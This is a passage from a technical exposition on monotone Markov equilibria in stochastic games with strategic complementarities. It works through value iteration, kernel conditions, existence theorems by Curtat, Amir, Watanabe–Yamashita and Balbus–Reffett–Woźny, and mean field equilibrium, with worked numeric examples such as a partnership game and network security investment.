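Suppose first that z is fixed. The bracket is then a constant, and it is nonnegative because V is nondecreasing in the state. The expected value is therefore supermodular in x and a whenever q is. If the bracket were negative, complements in q would become substitutes in the expected value.

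Moving from action 0 to action 1 adds q(x, 1, z) − q(x, 0, z) to the probability of the good state, and the expected gain is this difference times the bracket. As z rises, the difference does not fall because q has increasing differences, and the bracket does not fall because V has increasing differences. Both are nonnegative, so their product does not fall. The kernel has to be monotone because, if a higher action made the good state less likely, a larger bracket would make that action less attractive.

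The general argument also treats the two roles of z separately. When z rises only inside V, the increase in V is nondecreasing in x′, so its average is larger under the higher distribution that a higher x or a produces. When z then rises inside the kernel, the third kernel condition applies directly because V is nondecreasing. Adding the two inequalities shows that the expected value has increasing differences between (x, a) and z. The objective W has the same properties, because addition and multiplication by a positive number preserve them.

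### Choosing the best action

The next function in the calculation is the maximum of W over the available actions, and maximising can destroy complementarity. Suppose a player's own state x and the others' state z are each 0 or 1, and the player can choose to earn either x or z. For each fixed action, x and z do not interact. But the player will choose whichever is larger, so raising x from 0 to 1 gains 1 if z = 0 and nothing if z = 1. This makes x and z substitutes in the maximised payoff, because a higher x favours the first action and a higher z favours the second.

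This cannot happen if W is supermodular in (x, a) and has increasing differences between (x, a) and z. Take states x₁ ≤ x₂ and contributions z₁ ≤ z₂. Let a₁ be optimal at (x₁, z₂) and a₂ at (x₂, z₁), which are the two mismatched pairs. Write m for the smaller of the two actions and M for the larger. Supermodularity gives

W(x₁, a₁, z₂) + W(x₂, a₂, z₂) ≤ W(x₁, m, z₂) + W(x₂, M, z₂).

By increasing differences, raising z from z₁ to z₂ adds at least as much at (x₂, a₂) as at (x₁, m), which is lower in both entries:

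W(x₁, m, z₂) − W(x₁, m, z₁) ≤ W(x₂, a₂, z₂) − W(x₂, a₂, z₁).

Adding the two inequalities and cancelling leaves

W(x₁, a₁, z₂) + W(x₂, a₂, z₁) ≤ W(x₁, m, z₁) + W(x₂, M, z₂).

The left side is the sum of the best values at the mismatched pairs (x₁, z₂) and (x₂, z₁). The right side is at most the sum of the best values at the matched pairs (x₁, z₁) and (x₂, z₂). So the optimised value has increasing differences in x and z.

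The value function is also nondecreasing in x, because a player in a higher state can copy the action that would be optimal in a lower one, with a current payoff at least as high and a next state at least as good. Adlakha and Johari also let the set of available actions move up with the state, as long as the best current payoff does not fall. If the copied action is then too low to be available, the player can take the action with the best current payoff. That action is higher than the copied one, so it also leads to a better next state.

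The maximisation step has a longer history outside games. Topkis proved in 1978 that if a function is jointly supermodular in several variables, maximising over some of them leaves a supermodular function of the rest. Hopenhayn and Prescott used this result in 1992 to build a theory of monotone dynamic programming for a single decision-maker. Dziewulski and Quah extended their method by showing that weaker conditions on the current payoff are sometimes enough, and that the method can also work for people who do not know the probabilities and judge each action by the worst distribution they consider possible.

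### Starting from zero

Let V₀ be zero everywhere. It trivially is nondecreasing and has increasing differences. Let V₁ be the maximum of W when V₀ is used as the value of the future, V₂ the maximum when V₁ is used, and so on. This procedure is called value iteration, and Vₖ is the most a player can earn with k periods left. Repeating the same steps shows that every Vₖ has both properties. The sequence converges to V*, the true value of the infinite game, because a payoff k periods away has a weight of only βᵏ. V* has both properties too, because they are weak inequalities and so are preserved in the limit.

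With V* in the objective, Topkis's monotonicity theorem applies to the player's actual choice, so the largest and smallest optimal actions are both nondecreasing in the player's state and in what the others contribute.

For example, suppose a firm's state x is 0 or 1 and the firm earns 2x(1 + z), where z is the average state of the other firms. The firm can invest (a = 1) at a cost of 1 or not invest (a = 0). Its next state is 1 with probability (x + a + z)/3, and the discount factor is 0.9. Let D be the value of being in state 1 minus the value of being in state 0. Investing raises the firm's discounted expected future value by 0.9 × D/3 = 0.3D in either state, so each round of value iteration replaces D with 2(1 + z) + 0.3D.

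| Periods left | D if z = 0 | D if z = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 2 | 4 |
| 2 | 2.60 | 5.20 |
| 3 | 2.78 | 5.56 |
| No end | 2.86 | 5.71 |

D is never negative, and it is never lower for z = 1 than for z = 0. The investment pays off one period later, so the firm invests if 0.3D is at least 1, where D comes from the row above. If all the others are in state 0, it never invests. If they are all in state 1, it invests in every period except the last, because no period follows it. In the infinite-horizon game, it invests when z is at least 1/6.

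The result that actions rise with the state depends on z being fixed. The game of the two cafés meets all the kernel conditions, yet in one of its equilibria both cafés promote only when the street is quiet, each because the other does. When there are few players, z is the others' current behaviour and changes with the state, so the one-step argument also requires a proof that the others' strategies are nondecreasing.

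### Kernels that pass the test

With more than two states, say 0, 1, …, n, the expected value of a function V of the next state is

V(0) + [V(1) − V(0)] P(x′ ≥ 1) + … + [V(n) − V(n−1)] P(x′ ≥ n).

When V is nondecreasing, every bracket is nonnegative, and the brackets can be any nonnegative numbers. A failure at one threshold therefore cannot be offset by the others, so the kernel passes exactly when, for every threshold t, the probability of reaching at least t has the required properties in x, a and z.

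Mixture kernels are the standard way to meet this requirement. Let F and G be two fixed distributions of the next state, with F dominating G. The kernel draws from F with probability q(x, a, z) and from G otherwise:

P(· | x, a, z) = q(x, a, z) F + (1 − q(x, a, z)) G.

The expected value of V is its average under G plus q times the difference between its averages under F and G. This difference is nonnegative for every nondecreasing V, so the formula has the same form as in the two-state case. If q is nondecreasing, is supermodular in (x, a) and has increasing differences between (x, a) and z, the kernel meets all the conditions. The probability in the investment example is a special case of the one in Adlakha and Johari, which is the sum of the state, the action and the others' mean state, divided by the largest value this sum can take.

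They apply such a kernel to a market in which traders search for partners. A trader with search productivity x who makes effort a earns xaη − c(a), where η is the average effort of the others and c(a) is the cost of effort. The gain from extra effort is higher for more productive traders and in more active markets. Productivity, own effort and the others' average effort also build experience, so the probability of drawing next period's productivity from F rises with x + a + η. Here the other traders matter through their actions rather than their states, but the one-step argument is the same.

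Mixture kernels are convenient, but they restrict how a state can change. The current state affects only the probabilities of drawing from F and G, not the distributions themselves. A firm with capital of 9 and a firm with capital of 1 have different probabilities of drawing from G, but G is the same for both. This can suit reputations or chance discoveries, but it poorly describes machinery that wears out by a few per cent a year.

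### Why linear dynamics fail

The most common way to model gradual change is

x′ = Ax + Ba + W,

where A and B are positive constants and W is random noise. Part of the current state survives, the action adds to it, and luck moves the result up or down. These dynamics are monotone, and nothing in them looks like substitution. They generally violate stochastic supermodularity all the same.

Suppose x′ = x + a without noise, where x and a are each 0 or 1. Reaching at least 2 requires both a high state and a high action, so x and a are complements for this threshold. Reaching at least 1 requires only one of them, so they are substitutes for that threshold. Raising the action from 0 to 1 increases the continuation value by V(1) − V(0) in the low state and by V(2) − V(1) in the high state. The gain is larger in the high state only if V is convex.

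Noise does not usually change this. Adlakha and Johari let W be 1 or −1 with equal probability, so the expected value is the average of V(Ax + Ba + 1) and V(Ax + Ba − 1). Its cross-derivative in x and a is AB times the average of V″ at those two points, so state and action are substitutes if V is concave there.

Value functions are usually concave, because an extra unit of capital or security tends to be worth less to those who already have a lot. For example, let V(x′) = 10x′ − x′²/2 for states between 0 and 10. Without noise and with A = B = 1, raising the action from 0 to 1 increases V by 8.5 in state 1 but by only 5.5 in state 4. If the current payoff were convex in the state, V would be convex too, since a maximum of convex functions is convex, and linear dynamics would then pass the test. But any upper limit on the state would flatten V near the top, so V would no longer be convex there.

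### Choosing the destination instead of the action

Linear dynamics fail when a is the choice variable, but one can instead treat the player as choosing h = Ax + Ba, the point that the state would reach without noise. From a given state, choosing an action is the same as choosing h, and the distribution of x′ depends on x and a only through h.

In the new description, the kernel depends on h and perhaps z, but not separately on x. Supermodularity in (x, h) is then automatic, because for a given h the current state makes no difference to the future. The state now matters through the cost. Someone who starts lower needs a larger action to reach the same h. If the action costs c(a), the cost of reaching h from x is

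C(x, h) = c((h − Ax)/B).

When c is convex, raising h by a given amount costs less from a higher state x. With A = B = 1 and c(a) = a², raising h from 5 to 6 costs 25 − 16 = 9 from state 1 and 4 − 1 = 3 from state 4. So the current payoff is supermodular in x and h.

In the example with V(x′) = 10x′ − x′²/2, suppose the player chooses once, with no noise or discounting. The best action equates the marginal value 10 − (x + a) with the marginal cost 2a, so a = (10 − x)/3. From state 1 the player chooses a = 3 and reaches 4, and from state 4 it chooses a = 2 and reaches 6. The destination rises with the state while the action falls. The change of variables does not change the player's behaviour, and complementarity holds only for the destination. For a fixed state, though, a player who chooses a higher destination because z has risen must also take a higher action.

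Adlakha and Johari prove that this works for what they call separable games. The current payoff must have the form v(x, z) − c(a), with actions from a fixed interval. The benefit v must be nondecreasing in x and have increasing differences in x and z, and the cost c must be nondecreasing and convex. The kernel may depend on x and a only through one number h(x, a). This function need not be linear; it is enough for h to be supermodular, nondecreasing in both arguments and concave in the action. Concavity means that each further unit of action raises h by less, so a further increase in h takes more extra action from players in low states, who already need larger actions to reach the same h. The distribution of the next state must be stochastically nondecreasing in h and z, with stochastically increasing differences in h and z.

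The set of reachable destinations moves up with the state, so a player in a high state may be unable to copy an action taken in a low state, because its destination is too low to reach. The player in the high state can then choose the smallest action, which costs the least and still leads to a higher destination, so the value remains nondecreasing in the state.

Computer security is a natural application. Let x be a machine's security level, which investment raises and which decays as software ages, and let p(x) be the probability of a direct breach, which falls with x. If there is no direct breach, the machine may still catch an infection from a random other machine, with probability m, the average of p over the network. With a loss of 1 from either event, the benefit is

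v = −p(x) − (1 − p(x))m.

Reducing one's own p by 0.1 gains 0.1(1 − m), which is 0.04 if m = 0.6 and 0.08 if m = 0.2. Protection is therefore worth more in a safer network. The gain is never negative, since m is at most 1. With a convex cost of investment, the game is separable and has the required complementarities, even though the security level follows linear dynamics.

Hopenhayn and Prescott's model, as Dziewulski and Quah describe it, avoids the difficulty in a similar way. The decision-maker chooses next period's state directly, and chance enters only through an outside variable whose distribution the choice cannot affect. Complementarity then carries over if current payoffs and continuation values are supermodular and high values of the outside variable make high values more likely next period, in the sense of stochastic dominance.

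So a modeller can have either a flexible payoff or a flexible kernel. The search market needs a mixture kernel because its payoff xaη − c(a) multiplies state and action, so it does not separate. The security game's payoff does separate, so its dynamics can be gradual and realistic. The change of variables also requires states, actions and destinations to be single numbers. A firm that maintains both machines and a brand has no single h to choose, and Adlakha and Johari left that case open.

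## Which conditions guarantee a Markov equilibrium with finitely many players?

The one-step argument treats the other players' behaviour as fixed. With finitely many players, that behaviour responds to the state, so each step of the calculation must solve for an equilibrium among the players rather than just one player's best action.

Suppose the players expect values v from the next period on. In each state they then in effect play a one-shot game, called the auxiliary game. If this game has complementarities, it has a least and a greatest pure equilibrium. It may have several equilibria, and the one selected in each state must produce payoffs that preserve the complementarities one period earlier. If the dynamic game has no last period, the payoffs from the selected equilibria must also equal v.

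### Games with a last period

Only the first problem arises when the horizon is finite. Watanabe and Yamashita (2017), in *Existence of a Pure Strategy Equilibrium in Markov Games with Strategic Complementarities*, solve it for games with finitely many states and actions. They assume that each player's payoff is supermodular in the player's own action, has increasing differences between that action and both the others' actions and the state, and does not fall when the state or the others' actions rise. They also assume that the expected value, under the transition kernel, of every nondecreasing function of the next state has the same properties.

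Their proof works backwards from the last period, selecting the greatest equilibrium in each period. In the last period, a higher state raises every player's gain from higher actions, so the greatest equilibrium rises with the state. Equilibrium payoffs rise too, because a player in a higher state can copy the action that was optimal in a lower one, while the others' actions are at least as high. Values are therefore nondecreasing in the state, as the kernel conditions require, so the same argument applies to the period before.

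The two-café game meets these conditions. Nobody promotes in the last period, so a busy street is then worth 4 more than a quiet one. One period earlier, this difference makes promoting worthwhile if the other café promotes (the threshold is 2.22) but not if it doesn't (the threshold is then 5.56). In the greatest equilibrium, both cafés promote in that period, whether the street is busy or quiet. The difference in value stays at 4, so they do the same in every earlier period. The theorem gives a nondecreasing greatest equilibrium, but other equilibria need not be nondecreasing.

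The kernel conditions are hard to meet when each player has a separate state. Watanabe and Yamashita apply their theorem to firms that set prices and invest in the appeal of their products, where each product's appeal moves independently. They must check the kernel on every increasing set, which is a set of states that also contains every state above any of its members. They treat all such sets as rectangles, where every firm has at least a certain appeal, but the set where at least one firm has high appeal is also increasing and isn't a rectangle.

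Suppose a firm reaches high appeal with probability 0.3 if it does not invest and 0.6 if it does. If its rival does not invest, the firm's investment raises the chance that at least one of them has high appeal from 0.51 to 0.72. If the rival invests, the chance rises only from 0.72 to 0.84. The investments are therefore substitutes in raising this probability, so the example fails the conditions it was meant to illustrate. The theorem is unaffected, but the same failure occurs whenever each player's action affects only its own state and the random outcomes are independent across players. Conditions of this kind therefore suit a state that all players share, such as the level of demand, much better than separate capital stocks.

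### Why a unique equilibrium helps in the infinite game

With no last period, the values must be a fixed point of the map from continuation values v to the equilibrium payoffs of the auxiliary game. Curtat (1996), in *Markov equilibria of stochastic games with complementarities*, used a topological fixed-point theorem, which relies on continuity, to prove that such a fixed point exists. According to Vives and Vravosinos, the proof assumes that payoffs are smooth, have complementarities in every period and rise with the state and rivals' actions. It also assumes that the transition kernel is smooth, has complementarities and shifts toward higher states as the current state and actions rise. Payoffs and the kernel must both satisfy strict diagonal dominance.

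Diagonal dominance means that a player's own action affects the player's marginal payoff more strongly than all the other actions combined. If actions are single numbers, the condition on payoffs is

∂²uᵢ/∂aᵢ² + Σ ∂²uᵢ/∂aᵢ∂aⱼ < 0,

where the sum runs over the other players j. In the effort game of the first section, the first term is −1 and the second is 0.5. The total is −0.5, so the condition holds, and it forces the equilibrium to be unique. If two equilibria differed by at most d in any player's effort, each player's best response could differ by at most 0.5d between them, so d would have to be zero.

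The café game violates the condition and can have more than one equilibrium. Let D be the extra value of a busy street. When D is below 2.22, the only equilibrium is that neither café promotes, and when D is above 5.56, the only one is that both do. Between these values, both outcomes are equilibria. If we always select the greatest equilibrium, each café's payoff jumps up by 0.4 as D passes 2.22. If we always select the least, it jumps by 2.5 at 5.56. The map from values to payoffs is discontinuous under either rule, so we cannot apply Schauder's theorem, which gives a fixed point for a continuous map of a compact convex set into itself.

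Keeping all the equilibria doesn't help either. The Fan–Glicksberg theorem, which extends Kakutani's to spaces of functions, allows a map to have many values, but they must form a convex set, and between the two thresholds the equilibrium payoffs are a few isolated points. Balbus, Reffett and Woźny (2014), in *A constructive study of Markov equilibria in stochastic games with strategic complementarities*, identify this as the reason Curtat's approach needs diagonal dominance. A unique equilibrium removes the difficulty, because there is nothing to select and the payoffs move continuously with v.

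Schauder's theorem also needs a compact set of candidate functions, and Curtat's Lipschitz bounds provide one. A function is Lipschitz with constant M if it never changes by more than M times the change in the state. Nondecreasing functions that share an upper bound and a Lipschitz constant form a compact convex set. Diagonal dominance also keeps equilibrium strategies within such a constant. If a parameter t replaces the 1 in the effort game, the equilibrium is 2t. Its slope of 2 is one divided by the dominance margin of 0.5, so the slope goes to infinity as the margin shrinks to zero.

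Balbus and colleagues note that the Lipschitz bounds in these assumptions exclude payoffs whose slope becomes infinite near zero, such as the Cobb–Douglas functions that economists routinely use. The assumptions also require diagonal dominance, which strong complementarities violate, so they exclude the coordination problems that make these games interesting.

Under the same assumptions, Amir (2002), in *Complementarity and diagonal dominance in discounted stochastic games*, showed that the finite-horizon game has exactly one Markov equilibrium, which can be found by repeatedly deleting dominated strategies. Its strategies and values are nondecreasing and Lipschitz in the state. The infinite-horizon game may still have several equilibria, because even if each continuation value v gives a unique equilibrium, more than one v may equal the values of the equilibrium it gives.

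Nowak (2007), in *On stochastic games in economics*, showed that many existence results for stationary equilibria in economics follow from the earlier theorem on games with a public signal, such as a coin toss that everyone can see. They follow because the auxiliary game has only one equilibrium. The players then have nothing to coordinate with the signal, so an equilibrium with the signal is also one without it. Horst's 2005 theorem belongs to the same family because it concerns weakly interacting players, whose rivals have limited influence on them. Escobar (2013) finds such results unsatisfactory for models of industries, and stresses that his own theorem needs neither a limit on the number of firms nor a kernel that is linear in the actions.

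### Monotone strategies that may jump

One can drop the Lipschitz bounds if strategies and values are known to be nondecreasing, because monotonicity also gives compactness. Nondecreasing functions on an interval can jump, but only at countably many points, and every uniformly bounded sequence of them has a subsequence that converges pointwise.

Amir (2010), in *Discounted stochastic games with strategic complementarities*, proves existence in this larger class when the payoffs and the kernel satisfy complementarity and monotonicity conditions. The proof uses lattice methods and does not assume concavity. It establishes a pure Markov equilibrium for a finite horizon and a stationary one for an infinite horizon, with nondecreasing strategies and values that may be discontinuous. Amir's applications include search with learning, competition between firms that learn by doing, and resource extraction.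 According to the published abstract, states and actions can have several dimensions. Watanabe and Yamashita report that an unpublished 2009 version covered only one-dimensional states and actions. Balbus and colleagues describe a 2005 manuscript as limited to a one-dimensional state.

Balbus and Woźny (2016), in *A Strategic Dynamic Programming Method for Studying Short-Memory Equilibria of Stochastic Games*, reach a related result with a one-dimensional state and a method that does not require selecting an equilibrium. They start with the set of all bounded nondecreasing value functions that satisfy a mild continuity condition. They keep only the functions that are payoffs of some nondecreasing equilibrium of the auxiliary game with a continuation v from the same set, then repeat this step with the smaller set. The sets shrink but never become empty.

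Any value function that remains after every round has a continuation value function that also remains. Repeating this step gives a sequence of value functions that describes an equilibrium. The players' strategies depend only on the current state and the date, so they are Markov, but they need not be stationary because the value function may change each period. The transition kernel must also give zero probability to every individual state, so that the countably many points where a limit function jumps do not affect expected values.

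### A worst state that ends the game

Curtat's and Amir's theorems, and that of Balbus and Woźny, use values that are nondecreasing in the state. Balbus, Reffett and Woźny avoid this requirement by restricting the kernel instead. Their next state comes from a mixture

Q(· | s, a) = g₀(s, a) δ₀ + g₁(s, a) λ₁(· | s) + … + g_J(s, a) λ_J(· | s).

With probability g₀ the state drops to 0, the worst state, and stays there forever. Here δ₀ is the distribution that puts probability 1 on state 0. With probability gⱼ the next state is drawn from the distribution λⱼ, which may depend on the current state but not on the actions. The weights g₁ to g_J are nondecreasing and supermodular in the actions, so one player's effort makes another's more effective at avoiding the drop.

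Payoffs lie between 0 and some bound ū, and they are 0 in the worst state whatever the players do. Each player's payoff is supermodular in their own action, has increasing differences between that action and the others' actions, and rises with the others' actions. Payoffs must be measurable in the state but can otherwise vary with it in any way.

Since the value of state 0 is zero, the expected continuation value is

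g₁(s, a) E₁ + … + g_J(s, a) E_J,

where Eⱼ is the average of the player's value function under λⱼ. These averages are nonnegative because values are never negative. For a given state they are also constants, since λⱼ does not depend on the actions. The sum is therefore nondecreasing and supermodular in the actions, like the weights.

The argument does not require the value function to rise with the state. If the lower of two possible states is worth 5 and the higher is worth 3, and λ₁ gives each an even chance, then E₁ is 4 and the argument still works. The mixture kernels of the previous section did need a nondecreasing value function, to ensure that drawing from F was worth at least as much as drawing from G. Here G is replaced by a distribution that puts all its probability on the worst state, and no distribution can have a lower expected value than that.

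### Iterating from below and from above

For any values v, let L(v) be the payoffs in the least equilibrium of each state's auxiliary game, and U(v) the payoffs in the greatest. Both maps are nondecreasing. If v rises, avoiding the drop becomes more valuable, so every player gains more from higher actions and the least equilibrium rises. A player who kept the old action would now earn at least as much, because the others' actions and the continuation values are both higher. The new equilibrium action does at least as well, so L(v) does not fall. The argument for U is the same.

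Applying L repeatedly, starting from v = 0, gives a sequence that never falls, because the first step cannot lower the values and so no later step does. Applying U repeatedly, starting from ū in every state except 0, gives a sequence that never rises. Both sequences are monotone and bounded in each state, so they converge. The actions converge as well. At every step, no player gains by deviating from the equilibrium of the auxiliary game, and this remains true in the limit because payoffs and weights are continuous in the actions. Both limits are therefore stationary Markov equilibria in pure strategies.

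These are also the least and greatest stationary equilibria. If μ is the value of any stationary equilibrium, then μ is an equilibrium payoff in the auxiliary game it defines, so L(μ) ≤ μ ≤ U(μ). Since 0 ≤ μ, we have L(0) ≤ L(μ) ≤ μ. Applying L repeatedly keeps the sequence from below under μ, and the sequence from above likewise stays above μ. Balbus and Woźny add that, when both sets of assumptions hold, the same bounds also contain the values of the nonstationary Markov equilibria that their method finds.

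Tarski's theorem does not apply directly because strategies must be measurable. The least upper bound of an uncountable collection of measurable functions need not be measurable, so the set of candidate functions is not a complete lattice. The iteration avoids this problem because it uses only the limit of a single sequence of measurable functions, which is always measurable.

After k steps, the sequence from below gives the payoffs in the least equilibrium of a game that ends after k periods. A researcher who solves longer and longer finite games, always choosing the least equilibrium, therefore approaches the least equilibrium of the infinite game.

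### The partnership game

Balbus and colleagues illustrate the method with two partners who each decide every period whether to work or quit. The state is a pair of returns (s₁, s₂), each between 0 and 1, which both partners see before choosing. The first partner's current payoffs are below, and the second's are symmetric.

| First partner | Second partner works | Second partner quits |
|---|---|---|
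| Works | s₁ | s₁ − 0.8 |
| Quits | 0.2 | 0 |

A partner who works alone loses 0.8, and one who quits while the other works gains 0.2. If both work, the partnership survives with probability (s₁ + s₂)/2, and new returns are drawn uniformly. If only one works, the probability of survival is a quarter of that. If neither works, or if the partnership ends, both returns are 0 for ever. The discount factor is 0.9.

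The theorem's assumptions exclude negative payoffs, and some payoffs here are negative. The method still works because each partner can get at least 0 by quitting, and once the returns are 0, quitting is the only equilibrium.

The returns after survival do not depend on the past, so a single number M, a partner's expected value from a new draw, summarises the future. If the second partner works, the first does so too when

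s₁ + 0.3375M(s₁ + s₂) ≥ 0.2.

If the second partner quits, the first works only when

s₁ + 0.1125M(s₁ + s₂) ≥ 0.8.

For any M, these conditions give the least and greatest equilibria in every state. Averaging a partner's payoff over all states gives the next M. The sequence of M values from above starts at 10, the value of earning 1 forever.

| Step | M from below | M from above |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 |
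| 1 | 0.22 | 5.00 |
| 2 | 0.30 | 2.75 |
| 3 | 0.34 | 1.73 |
| 4 | 0.35 | 1.27 |
| Limit | 0.37 | 0.87 |

In the greatest equilibrium, both partners work in about 91% of states and both quit in the rest. In the least, both work in about 39%, both quit in 57%, and one works alone in the remaining 4%. For example, with returns of 0.5 each, both work in the greatest equilibrium and both quit in the least.

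Future payoffs can also lead partners to work when they would quit in a one-shot game. With returns of 0.1 and 0.7, if the second partner works, the first earns 0.1 by working and 0.2 by quitting, so the partnership collapses in a one-shot game. In the greatest equilibrium, working also raises the chance of survival from 0.1 to 0.4. This gain is worth 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.87, or about 0.23, more than the 0.1 the partner gives up today.

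### How the theorems compare

| Theorem | State, actions and horizon | Payoffs | Kernel | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Curtat | Several dimensions, infinite horizon | Smooth; complementarities; rising in the state and others' actions; diagonal dominance | Smooth; complementarities; rising in the state and actions; diagonal dominance | Topological fixed point | Stationary equilibrium, nondecreasing and Lipschitz |
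| Amir, 2010 | Several dimensions, finite or infinite horizon | Complementarities and monotonicity; no concavity | Complementarities and monotonicity | Lattice programming | Markov equilibrium, stationary if the horizon is infinite; nondecreasing, may jump |
| Watanabe and Yamashita | All finite | Complementarities; rising in the state and others' actions | Complementarities; rising in the state and others' actions | Backward induction | Markov equilibrium, nondecreasing |
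| Balbus and Woźny | One-dimensional state, infinite horizon | Continuous; complementarities; rising in the state and others' actions | Complementarities; rising in the state and actions; no single state has positive probability | Shrinking sets of value functions | Markov equilibrium, nondecreasing, perhaps not stationary |
| Balbus and colleagues, 2014 | Several dimensions, infinite horizon | Complementarities between actions; rising in others' actions; zero in the worst state | Mixture with a drop to the worst state; weights rising and supermodular in actions | Iteration from below and above | Least and greatest stationary equilibria, perhaps not monotone |

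All five results require each player's payoff to rise with the others' actions, or a monotonicity condition that plays the same role. In each case, this ensures that a player's equilibrium payoff does not fall when the others' actions rise. Otherwise, the step from one period to the next would reverse the order.

### What stronger assumptions add

The iteration converges state by state, and it may be much slower in some states than in others. Balbus and colleagues get a stronger result under additional assumptions close to Curtat's. These are smooth payoffs and weights, complementarity between actions and the state, diagonal dominance, and distributions λⱼ that vary smoothly and do not move down as the state rises. The least and greatest equilibria are then Lipschitz in the state, and the convergence is uniform, so the largest error over all states shrinks to zero. Someone who computes an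 equilibrium numerically needs uniform convergence to trust the answer in every state.

The equilibrium values that are Lipschitz with a suitable constant also form a complete lattice. Tarski's theorem applies because the Lipschitz functions with that constant, unlike the measurable functions, form a complete lattice. Balbus and colleagues leave open whether the equilibrium strategies also form one.

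A different set of extra assumptions, which includes neither smoothness nor diagonal dominance, shows how the equilibria respond to outside changes. Suppose that increases in a parameter, such as a subsidy, and in the state both raise payoffs, the weights and each player's gain from higher actions. Suppose also that they shift the distributions λⱼ upwards and do not shrink the sets of available actions or move them down. Then the least and greatest equilibria, and their values, are nondecreasing in both the parameter and the state. The proof follows the iteration, whose starting values do not depend on the parameter. Each step preserves the order, so the limits are ordered too. A topological fixed-point theorem gives no such comparison unless the fixed point is unique, because it shows that an equilibrium exists without identifying which one.

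In the partnership game, reducing the loss from working alone from 0.8 to 0.7 raises M from 0.37 to 0.53 in the least equilibrium. The greatest equilibrium barely changes, because partners almost never work alone in it. Reducing this loss therefore mainly helps partners who expect little cooperation from each other.

### What the worst state allows and what it rules out

Price competition in durable goods, one of the paper's applications, shows the advantage of the mixture kernel. Firms set prices, and the state is the strength of demand. High prices today lead customers to keep their old products and wait, which makes it more likely that there is still demand tomorrow. Demand might also vanish for good, which is the worst state. Curtat's theorem also applies to a similar market, but requires that strong demand today make strong demand tomorrow more likely, and that prices rise with demand.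 Curtat justified this by arguing that firms cannot serve every customer when demand is high, so some come back. Balbus and colleagues do not need this justification, because their equilibrium prices do not have to rise with demand.

If the players are identical and each chooses a single number, the theorem does not require complementarity between their current actions. It is enough that payoffs and weights are concave in a player's own action. In a symmetric equilibrium, the best response to everyone else choosing x is x itself, so the equilibrium lies where the best-response curve crosses the diagonal. Higher continuation values lift the curve, which raises its highest and lowest crossings even if the curve slopes downwards. The paper applies this to private contributions to a public good, where everyone benefits from what the others give. Contributions are substitutes within a period,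 since each person gives less if others give more, but the iteration is still monotone from one period to the next.

*Markov Stationary Equilibria in Stochastic Supermodular Games* (Balbus, Reffett and Woźny, 2012) applies the same approach to players with private information. The transition kernel again includes a drop to the worst state, but the rest of it does not have to be a sum of products. The expected value of the next state only has to be continuous, nondecreasing and supermodular in the actions.

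The obvious objection is that few real games can collapse permanently at any moment. In the partnership game, the partnership has slightly less than an even chance of surviving each period even in the greatest equilibrium, so it typically ends within a few periods. More generally, if the drop can happen in almost every state, the game eventually reaches state 0 with certainty, and the only stable long-run distribution is permanent collapse. The model is therefore unsuitable for an industry that fluctuates indefinitely.

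Balbus and colleagues accept that the assumption can be restrictive but say it can be loosened. The absorbing state need not be the lowest state, as long as it has the lowest value and the auxiliary game has a unique equilibrium value there. The game may also have other absorbing states, and the probability of reaching state 0 can be zero in some states, which makes a non-trivial long-run distribution possible.

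Each of the weights g₁ to g_J must be nondecreasing in the actions. In a state where the drop is impossible whatever the players do, these weights always add up to 1, so none of them can rise unless another falls. They must therefore all be constant, and the players' actions have no influence on the next state. In this model, players can affect the future only by changing the risk of the drop. They cannot shift probability from a mediocre distribution to a good one, as a firm does when it invests to improve its prospects. A game can avoid the drop and still have actions that affect the next state only if the risk is zero at the actions the players choose, for instance when everyone makes the greatest possible effort.

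Still, the theorem covers cases that other approaches exclude. The drop puts positive probability on a single state, so the next state generally has no density, and the distributions λⱼ need not vary continuously with the current state. In the general theory, even a density does not guarantee a stationary equilibrium, but this theorem guarantees one without a density, a public signal or added noise.

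## What changes when there are very many players?

A Markov strategy specifies an action for every possible state of the game, and the number of states grows exponentially with the number of players. If ten firms each have one of 20 levels of capital, there are 20¹⁰ combinations, or about ten trillion. Even if a firm only needs to know its own level and how many rivals are at each level, it faces about 138 million situations. Computing an equilibrium this way is infeasible for a few hundred firms, and it is hard to believe that real firms play one. Similarly, the owner of one computer in a large network does not track the security level of every other machine.

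Adlakha and Johari argue that having many players can make the problem easier. In a large population, random changes in individual players' states roughly cancel out. A player can then treat the population state, which is the distribution of the other players' states, as constant and react only to their own state.

This also removes an obstacle from the previous section. With finitely many firms, a firm's future depends on every firm's next state, so the kernel conditions had to cover events such as "at least one firm has high appeal", for which the firms' investments are substitutes. If the population state is constant, a firm's future depends only on its own next state, so separate capital stocks with independent luck are no longer a problem.

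### Two maps and their fixed point

Let x be a player's own state, a the action and f the population state. The payoff π(x, a, f) and the transition kernel depend on the other players only through f, so it does not matter who is in which state. A strategy σ gives an action for each value of x. Two maps define the equilibrium:

- P(f) is the set of strategies that are optimal for a player who expects the population state to be f forever.
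- D(σ, f) is the set of distributions that reproduce themselves when everyone plays σ and the kernel is evaluated at f. If g is in this set and players' states follow g today, they also follow g tomorrow.

A mean field equilibrium is a pair (σ, f) with σ in P(f) and f in D(σ, f). The players expect the population to be at f, and the strategy σ they choose in response keeps it there.

In the investment example from the section on value iteration, a firm's next state is 1 with probability (x + a + z)/3, where z is now the share of firms in state 1. Investing is worthwhile in either state when z is at least 1/6.

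| Strategy | Optimal when | Share in state 1 that it reproduces, given z | Equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never invest | z ≤ 1/6 | z/2 | z = 0 |
| Invest only in state 1 | z = 1/6 | z | z = 1/6 |
| Invest only in state 0 | z = 1/6 | (1 + z)/3 | None |
| Always invest | z ≥ 1/6 | (1 + z)/2 | z = 1 |

The game has three mean field equilibria. A strategy is part of one only if it reproduces the share z and is optimal at z.

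### The six conditions

Adlakha and Johari (2013; preprint 2010) prove in *Mean Field Equilibrium in Dynamic Games with Strategic Complementarities* that an equilibrium exists under six conditions. The first five are mostly the same conditions that carried complementarity from one period to the next.

1. The payoff is nondecreasing in x and supermodular in (x, a), so players want high states and gain more from high actions there. It is also continuous in a and bounded across states.
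2. The payoff has increasing differences between (x, a) and f, which links the players.
3. The kernel is stochastically nondecreasing in x, a and f, stochastically supermodular in (x, a), and continuous in a, so high states and actions lead to high next states.
4. The kernel has stochastically increasing differences between (x, a) and f, so this effect is stronger when the population is high.
5. The available actions move up with the state without lowering the best current payoff, so a high state stays valuable.
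6. A technical condition keeps expected payoffs well defined. The preprint allows only countably many possible next states after any given state, action and population state, while the published version assumes continuity instead.

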